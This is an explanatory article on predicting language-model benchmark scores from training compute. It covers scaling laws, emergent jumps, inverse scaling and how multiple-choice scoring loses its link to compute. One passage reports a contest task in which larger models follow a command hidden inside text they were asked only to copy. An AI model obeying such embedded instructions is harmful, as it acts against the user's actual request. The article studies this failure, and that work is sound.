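# Predicting AI benchmark scores from training compute, and choosing evaluations that scale predictably

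## Training compute, pretraining loss and benchmark scores

Researchers try to predict how well a language model will score on a benchmark before it is trained, based on its training compute and the results of smaller models. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Since about 2020, researchers have known that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. However, scores on exam questions or programming problems often do not follow such a curve.

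Developers want to forecast scores before training a very large model because, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, it is usually feasible to train one only once, so the design has to be right beforehand. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, add that economists and governments want forecasts too, to plan for regulation, taxation and safety. They also quote the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI argues that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training improves decisions about safety and deployment. A forecast of next-token error is little use for these purposes, because nobody can reliably convert it into a prediction of harm or of effects on jobs.

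### Next-token prediction and its loss

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

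Pretraining loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens of text outside the training data, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat this as the natural upper limit. Good models have a loss of around 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the correct token.

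Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, since a long token is harder to guess than a short one. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers divide the total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes and report bits per byte. Hoffmann and colleagues compare two DeepMind models this way, the older Gopher and their own Chinchilla. On the web pages in the Pile, a public collection of text, Gopher's loss is 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla's is 0.667.

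### Counting the compute

The standard estimate of training compute needs only the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute by counting operations. When a token passes forward through a network with $N$ parameters, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, requires about twice as many, bringing the total to about $6N$ per token. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

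The estimate leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text the network processes at once, but omitting it rarely matters. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$.

Two models with the same $C$ can differ greatly, because a developer can use the compute to train a larger network or to train on more text. The tokens-per-parameter ratio, $D/N$, describes that choice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had a ratio of 1.7, and Chinchilla had a ratio of 20. The smallest OLMo model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 3,000. Going far past 20 can be practical because a small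 model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one. Loss depends on this ratio as well as on compute, so a forecaster needs to know both.

### The power law for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in each quantity they varied, provided the others were not holding the model back. For compute, optimally spent, the law is

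$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a fitted constant. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. These are small numbers, and the returns are correspondingly slow: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives $\log L = 0.050 \log C_c - 0.050 \log C$, a straight line with slope $-0.050$. This makes forecasting possible because a straight line has only a slope and an intercept, and a few small training runs are enough to estimate both. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by the same proportion, so a developer with runs at $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP can extend the line to predict the loss at $10^{23}$. This prediction assumes that the slope stays the same at higher compute, which the small runs cannot test.

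In one respect it cannot. A pure power law heads towards zero, and no model will ever predict text perfectly, because writers have real choices about what to put next. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their lines would have to level off for this reason, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Later in the same year *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) divided the loss into an irreducible constant, an estimate of the unpredictability of the data themselves, and a reducible remainder that follows the power law. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form, after training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

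$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training. Their fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

Minimising this expression with $6ND$ held equal to $C$ gives the best use of a compute budget. The loss along that optimum obeys $L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give $\gamma$ as 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for a similar exponent, exactly one sixth, and finds the Chinchilla data consistent with it. Because the straight line is now in $\log(L - E)$, the forecaster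 has to estimate $E$ from runs whose losses all lie well above it, and an error in $E$ bends the line.

### A good fit and a good backtest

A forecaster needs a curve that passes close to points that were not used to fit it. The history of the Chinchilla formula shows how much a curve's accuracy on new points can differ from its fit to the original ones.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by around 13% at a typical dataset size. The original constants imply that a model on Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter,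 whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used based on its other two methods.

Even a sound fit can mislead if the true curve bends outside the range of the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as $C^{0.50}$. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the growth in model size under the two rules differs by a factor of about five. To find out why the exponents differed, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to simulate training runs for 20 models of the sizes in the Kaplan study. Like that study, they left embedding parameters out of the model size. These parameters store a vector for each token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small network. A power law fitted to the simulated runs had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's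 result. The underlying relation was not a power law over that range, but the range was short enough that it resembled one.

Forecasters can backtest a scaling law by fitting it only to smaller or older models, then checking its predictions on larger or newer ones. Bryant and Liu hold back roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute. The Chinchilla formula then misses the loss by about 2% on the Chinchilla data, but by about 17% on a set of small transformers trained on many repetitions of the same children's stories. The larger error is unsurprising because the formula doesn't distinguish fresh text from repeated text. Bryant and Liu also stress that fitted constants apply only to one architecture, dataset and training recipe. Forecasters therefore like to use a model ladder, a series of models trained with a single recipe at increasing compute.

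A backtest is hard to interpret without its extrapolation factor, the compute of the model being predicted divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues chose a size for Chinchilla using nine compute budgets, the largest $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which gives a factor of about 200. Fits can disagree even at much smaller factors. *Skaling* (2026) compares several fits to a large public set of training runs and extends them by a factor of only ten, to $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At that compute, the optimal ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and 20 to 40 under the alternatives.

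The models in the ladder need to vary in tokens per parameter as well as in scale. If every model has 20 tokens per parameter, then $D = 20N$, and the data can barely distinguish the penalty for a small network from the penalty for short training. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes this argument formally for four families of scaling law. A fixed ratio is therefore a poor design for an experiment meant to predict other models, even though it is a reasonable way to train a single model.

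### From answers to scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator usually computes the probability the model gives to each listed answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct.

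Other tests have the model generate an answer. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the generated text matches a reference answer. This works well for a number or a name but badly for code, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran the code instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with automatic tests that a correct solution must pass.

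They report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it they draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems the quantity

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 1 of 200 samples is correct, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@100 is 50%. Chen and colleagues found that their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A HumanEval score is therefore hard to interpret without its $k$.

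Every benchmark has a floor, the score of a model with no ability at the task. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing. On benchmarks where the model generates its answers, the floor is close to zero. GPT-3, for example, scored 0% on HumanEval. A score at the floor does not show how close the model is to its first success. Some scores stay at the floor over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, a pattern known as an emergent ability.

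Forecast errors on benchmarks are normally given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In 2021, for example, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, would be 57.1% in June 2022. Chinchilla had reached 67.6% by that March, so the forecast was at least 10.5 points too low. That error is about a seventh of the test's usable range, which runs from 25% (random guessing) to 100%.

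Chinchilla and Gopher also give an idea of how precisely one would have to predict loss to predict a benchmark score. The losses below come from applying the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to each model's size and amount of training data. The MMLU scores are from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
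| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute, as $6ND$ | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Loss according to the formula | 2.00 nats | 1.97 nats |
| MMLU accuracy | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The calculated losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by a little over 1%, and their measured bits per byte on web pages differ by 3.5%. The comparison is rough because the models also had different optimizers and slightly different mixtures of text. Still, a gap of a few percent in loss accompanied a 7.6-point gap in MMLU accuracy, so a loss forecast that is off by 2%, which is respectable in a backtest, could leave several points of accuracy uncertain. Chinchilla was better overall but scored lower than Gopher on MMLU's college mathematics questions, 32% to 37%.

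## How irregularly benchmark scores change as models grow

Gopher and Chinchilla are only two models, and a reversal in one subject could be due to chance. Researchers found much larger irregularities when they compared models of increasing size within whole families. Some scores stay at their lowest level and then jump, while others fall as the models grow, and a few of those later recover.

### Sudden jumps

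*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth fall of the loss with abrupt changes on particular tasks. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions right. That model therefore had some ability at arithmetic, but its 8% on three-digit addition was a poor basis for predicting 80% at the next size up.

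Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on a single task to daily weather, which varies much more than a seasonal average. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of what the model does, so the score on that task can change quickly with little effect on the loss.

Some of the abruptness in scores comes from large gaps in size between models. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of about 14 times in compute. On MMLU, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to chance, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The next smaller Gopher model has 7.1 billion parameters and used about 1/43 as much compute. With so few points, nobody can tell whether the score jumped at some size or rose steadily across the gap, though the difference matters little to a forecaster who has only the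 smaller models.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveyed emergent abilities in several model families. On an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 models began to beat chance at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while models from Google's LaMDA family needed about $10^{23}$, five times as much. The threshold evidently depends on the model family as well as the task. Similarly, the 62-billion-parameter model from PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it was trained with less compute than either.

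When scores stay at chance as models grow, people can also misdiagnose the cause. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were still at chance at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM then beat chance at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about five times Chinchilla's compute, without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

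Wei, Tay and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see on which kinds of task scores jump. They separated tasks whose scores rose smoothly, tasks whose scores stayed near chance and then jumped, which they called emergent, and tasks whose scores stayed flat. Forty tasks fitted no category, for instance because their scores were too noisy or unrelated to scale. Two of the researchers had to agree before a task was labelled emergent, though they acknowledge that deciding whether a score is still close to chance takes judgment. They found no clear pattern by subject. Relatively few arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, even though some of the best-known early examples came from those subjects. Researchers still dispute how many of these jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

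### Scores that fall, and some that recover

Some benchmark scores even get worse as models get better at predicting text, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with cash prizes for examples and tested the entries on models trained with $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so that entrants could not tailor a task to the quirks of one model family. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a prize.

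One winner, Modus Tollens, tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from two statements. One example gives the statements "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and the conclusion "John doesn't have a pet", which is valid. In the model families that the organisers tested for the contest, the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%. The drop is so large partly because the correct answer to every question happens to be "Yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference from "Yes" to "No" is enough to move its score from near 100% to near 0%. The direction of the change is consistent, but its size is a poor measure of how much the models' reasoning changed.

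The contest paid for examples of inverse scaling, so its results don't measure how common the effect is, but they do show that it can hold across model families trained by different companies. Wrong labels could also produce the effect, because a better model would disagree with the answer key more often. To check for this, the organisers had people review samples from every winning task, and the reviewers agreed with at least 98% of the labels.

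Several of the declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores still fell on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and followed a U-shape on the other six, first falling and then rising. The accuracies below, in percent, are for four of the tasks.

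| PaLM parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

The Hindsight Neglect task suggests how a score can fall and then rise as models grow. The model reads ten worked examples in which someone takes a bet, and has to say whether the decision was right. In the examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. In the final question, a player with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5 happens to win, but the correct answer is still that the bet was a mistake. Wei, Kim and colleagues propose that small models guess, medium-sized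 ones judge a bet by its outcome because that rule is easier to learn, and only large ones work out the expected value. They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. It would explain why medium-sized models score well below chance, since models that simply couldn't do the task would score close to chance.

Some of these curves are only loosely "U-shaped". McKenzie and colleagues object that on three of the six tasks, including Memo Trap, which asks for a famous phrase with a changed ending, the larger PaLM models still do worse than the small ones. By the published scores, the same is true of Modus Tollens, so the largest model scores higher than the smallest on only two of the six tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and one other task, the initial fall also occurs entirely between the two smallest models, and Google trained the smallest on only 40 billion tokens, compared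 with 780 billion for the others. Without that model, scores on all three tasks rise as the models grow.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. One winning task tests whether a model can copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command hidden inside it. Performance improved up to roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP, as models learned to follow the examples, and then got worse as they began to follow the hidden command. A forecast based only on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

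Whether a task shows inverse scaling can also depend on the prompt. In the table, scores fall steadily with model size on Redefine, which gives a familiar symbol a new meaning and then asks about it. When Wei, Kim and colleagues put one solved example before each question, all four PaLM models scored between 65% and 69% on Redefine. On the other three tasks where scores had kept falling, scores now fell and then rose as models grew (a U-shaped trend).

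Ordinary benchmarks also contain some problems on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, and on 115 of them (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more. The share ranged from 3.9% on MMLU's science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On those 115 problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. That gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers measured it on problems they had picked for having such a gap. Lower scores on a few percent of problems would usually be hard to notice in a benchmark's average.

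### Forty-six tasks in six classes

The famous jumps and prize-winning declines in benchmark scores might be rare exceptions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) investigated how rare they are by re-examining published results that they had not selected for being unusual. The data came from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of several sizes on different collections of text, tested them on 46 tasks, and proposed a simple law linking loss to score. The tasks include BoolQ and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

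Lourie and colleagues plotted each score against validation loss, which is a model's loss on a fixed body of text. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. They divided the other 28 into five classes. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone extends a straight line from the weaker models.

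| Class | The score as the loss falls | Result of extending the line |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along a straight line | A usable forecast |
| Inverse | Gets worse | Usable only while the decline lasts |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Wrong direction past the turn |
| Noisy | Improves, with widely scattered points | Large errors for individual models |
| Trendless | Shows no clear relation to the loss | No line to extend |
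| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises steeply, as on an S-shaped curve | Misses the rise |

The plots have loss on the horizontal axis, so they leave out any error in predicting loss from compute. A forecast that starts from compute is also subject to that error.

### How a task changes class

The same task can look regular or irregular depending on choices unrelated to the model's ability, such as which text is used to measure validation loss. Models trained on different data need a common validation text, since losses on different texts are not comparable, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with models pretrained on RedPajama, a broader public collection. They measured validation loss on C4 itself and on source code in 100 programming languages.

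On CoQA, which tests answers to a series of questions about a passage, the models pretrained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, because they reached good scores at a higher loss. When loss was measured on source code, the models pretrained on C4 looked better. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared far ahead when it was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama includes a good deal of code and C4 very little. A model pretrained on C4 predicts code badly, so by the time it reaches a given loss on code, it has become quite good at everything else.

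This comparison changed only the models' positions along the horizontal axis, not their CoQA scores. The reversal is therefore a problem for anyone who uses loss to forecast scores or choose between datasets, but it would not arise in a plot of score against compute.

The test's format and the range of models matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues (2025), measuring loss on C4 in both cases. From the Magnusson project, they used 200 saved models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the Gadre project but followed a clean scaling law in the Magnusson project. Gadre and colleagues had used a version with fewer answer choices, which raises the score expected from guessing. The projects also differed in model architecture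 and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

BoolQ showed the opposite pattern, with a trend in the first project but none visible in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. MMLU improved in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed. Mistakes in testing software can have a similar effect. Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA, a test of social reasoning, from their analysis because a version of the software marked wrong answers as correct.

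### How much weight the 39% can bear

The 39% is the share of tasks that one kind of curve fits, not the share that could be forecast. A steady decline is as easy to extend as a steady rise, and an S-shaped formula can fit an S-shaped curve if the models cover enough of it. Lourie and colleagues also give no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another analyst might classify some tasks differently. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of all benchmarks, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

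Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each of 66 tasks. The curves' average error was 3.56 percentage points, even though they were given the model's true loss at the point being forecast. The researchers then trained a small neural network, a more flexible method, to forecast scores from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points. On HellaSwag the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, so most of the curve's error there came from its formula. On BoolQ it fell only from 6.5 to 5.3, compared with 7.0 for guessing the average score from the training data.

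That is encouraging for tasks like HellaSwag, but developers face a harder forecasting problem. The network was given the scores from the first 20% of a training run and predicted the rest of the same run, so its predictions extended to at most five times the compute those scores covered. It never had to predict a large model's scores from those of small models alone.

The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for larger models, because the models tested were small. When a task is too hard for small models, their scores stay near the floor and the curve is flat or noisy. Three-digit addition, for example, would have seemed to show no trend to anyone who had only the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters. This is of little help to developers who have to forecast from small models, because they can see only the flat part of the curve.

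Lourie and colleagues caution that their data come from two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They claim only that these scaling laws are unreliable under current practice, and better technique might help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined one possible improvement: tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses before training. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, no scaling law for loss was visible after trying 4 combinations of settings at each size. One was clearly visible after 64 combinations and accurate after 256.

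Poor tuning is unlikely to explain much of the 39%, though. The 2026 paper adopts other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same abilities, however they reached that loss. If this is right, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so its point moves along the curve rather than off it. Careful tuning would then improve forecasts of loss but wouldn't straighten a breakthrough curve.

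Other researchers are more optimistic about predicting benchmark scores directly from compute, without predicting loss first. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites the 46-task study as evidence that benchmark forecasts are noisy. But it also cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025) for the view that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions.

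## How a multiple-choice score is computed, and where it loses its link to compute

Some of the irregularity in benchmark scores comes from how they are computed. A model responds to a multiple-choice question with probabilities, which the evaluator turns into a score in several steps. In a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step follows training compute. The probability of the correct answer follows compute closely, and most of the weakening in this relationship occurs when the wrong answers enter the calculation.

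### The steps from log likelihood to accuracy

Suppose a question has four answer choices and the evaluator has the model's probability for each. The score calculation starts with the log likelihood of the correct choice, $\log p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct})$. The label "Vocab" means that the probability is measured over everything the model could have written with its whole vocabulary, not just the four choices. This log likelihood is the model's loss on that one short answer, with the sign reversed.

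The first step undoes the logarithm. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log likelihood of the correct choice, its probability is

$$p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct}) = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$$

These probabilities are usually small, because a model could continue a question in a great many ways. The second step therefore discards everything that isn't a listed choice and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

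$$p^{\text{Choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{choice}_i)}$$

The wrong choices enter here for the first time, in the denominator. The third step produces the score. Accuracy gives the question 1 if the correct choice has the highest probability of those listed and 0 otherwise. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, uses all the probabilities:

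$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i \left(y_i - p^{\text{Choices}}(\text{choice}_i)\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on the correct choice gets 0, one that puts it all on a single wrong choice gets 2, and one that spreads it evenly over four choices gets 0.75.

Evaluators often correct for answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer tends to have a low probability whether or not it is right. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes dividing by the number of tokens or characters, and the test suite it used specifies a different correction for each benchmark. The correction can change which choice scores highest, but the steps that follow are the same.

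The second step, rescaling, doesn't affect accuracy. It divides every choice's probability by the same number, so the most probable choice stays the same. Accuracy depends on how the correct choice compares with the wrong ones, and rescaling is the first step where that comparison appears.

### Right, wrong and right again

An invented example shows how a steady improvement can turn into an erratic score. Three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, answer the same four-choice question.

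| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct choice | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Probabilities of the wrong choices | 0.008, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.035, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Log likelihood of the correct choice | −4.6 | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| Correct choice after rescaling | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong | Right |

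The probability of the correct choice triples from each model to the next, so its log likelihood rises along a straight line. A forecaster with only the small and medium models could extend that line and predict the large model's value exactly. The rescaled probability, however, falls before it rises. The medium model is three times as likely as the small one to produce the correct answer, but more than four times as likely to produce one particular wrong answer, so it gets the question wrong.

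Spearman correlation measures the decline. It compares the models' ranking by compute with their ranking by score, and is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, it is 1 for the log likelihood, 0.5 for the rescaled probability and the Brier score (counting lower as better), and 0 for accuracy.

### What happened to the correlation at each step

Schaeffer and colleagues made the same calculation for real questions. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC (a set of school science questions) and MMLU, whose 57 subjects they treated separately. They built six series of models from five public families.

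| Series | Models or checkpoints | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 9 | Size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Pythia 12B | 8 | Training so far, from 2 million to 300 billion tokens |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7 | Size and data together, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters |
| OLMo 7B | 7 | Training so far, from 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens |
| INCITE 7B | 6 | Training so far, from 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
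| LLM360 Amber | 13 | Training so far, up to 1.26 trillion tokens |

For every question and every series, the researchers calculated the correlation between compute and each quantity in the chain. A benchmark of a thousand questions gives a thousand correlations per series at each step, and they looked at how the distribution of these correlations shifts. This lets them see changes that would not show up in a benchmark's average.

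The main example is ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC. In each model family, the log likelihood of the correct choice had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Undoing the logarithm did not change the Spearman correlations, since it keeps the models in the same order. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score barely changed the distribution of correlations, and switching to accuracy lowered them further.

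Each series has only seven checkpoints, but chance cannot explain the 90%. If there were no real relationship, fewer than 3% of questions would have a Spearman correlation above 0.75.

Ties explain part of the final drop, from rescaled probability to accuracy. Accuracy on a single question takes only two values, so many models tie, which limits how high the correlation can be. With seven models, the Spearman correlation is at most 0.87 if all models up to some size get a question wrong and all larger ones get it right. If only the largest model gets it right, the correlation is 0.61. Such questions would count as having lost part of their link to compute, although their scores never fall as model size increases. Ties don't explain the larger drop, at rescaling, because rescaled probabilities are continuous and rarely tie.

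The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. To check it across all of them, Schaeffer and colleagues summarised each distribution of correlations in four ways, such as by its mean and its median, and asked how often the quantities came out in the expected order:

$$\log p^{\text{Vocab}} \;\geq\; p^{\text{Vocab}} \;>\; p^{\text{Choices}} \;\geq\; \text{Brier} \;>\; \text{Accuracy}$$

The order held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson correlation, 85.6% for Spearman, and 90.4% for Kendall. Pearson measures closeness to a straight line, and Kendall counts the pairs of models that rank in the same order by compute and by score. The researchers say they tested only strict inequalities, presumably the two steps marked ">", since the first two quantities always tie under Spearman and Kendall.

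These percentages are high, but the cases overlap heavily because the four summaries describe the same correlations and MMLU's many subjects each count as a separate case. An ordering also doesn't show how large each drop is. The ARC Challenge figures are more informative about that.

Whether the result applies to larger models depends partly on the range of models tested. Four of the six series each consist of checkpoints from a single training run, so they show how answers change as one model trains for longer. Only the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT series compare models of different sizes. The most heavily trained OLMo checkpoint used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, a sixth of Chinchilla's compute. INCITE was a slight outlier, and the researchers suspect that its training data included benchmark questions. Its checkpoints also cover only a fourfold range of compute, so there would be little trend to detect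 in any case.

### The gap between two rising quantities

A model gets a question right when the correct choice beats its strongest rival, the most probable of the wrong choices. In logarithms, this means that

$$\Delta = \log p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct}) - \max_j \log p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{wrong}_j) > 0$$

Compute can raise the first term steadily without raising $\Delta$, because the second term may rise too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on several benchmarks, the probabilities of the correct and wrong choices rose together, and both typically increased with compute.

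A larger model can give wrong answers a higher probability because it is better at recognising what sort of text belongs after a question, and test writers choose wrong answers of that sort. A question about a capital city, for example, lists other cities, and a model that has learned to expect a city there will give all of them a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues similarly interpret the combined probability of all the choices as a possible sign that the model was trained on text about the subject of the test.

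Subtracting one rising quantity from another removes much of the trend and can leave most of the noise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute raises the log likelihood of the correct choice by 1.0 and that of its strongest rival by 0.8, and that individual models scatter around each trend by about 0.2. The trend in the correct choice is then five times the scatter. The gap between the two choices rises by only 0.2 per tenfold increase, and if the two scatters are independent, the gap scatters by about 0.28, which is more than it rises. Any scatter the two choices shared, for example because a model happened to be good at a whole subject, would cancel in the difference and leave less noise.

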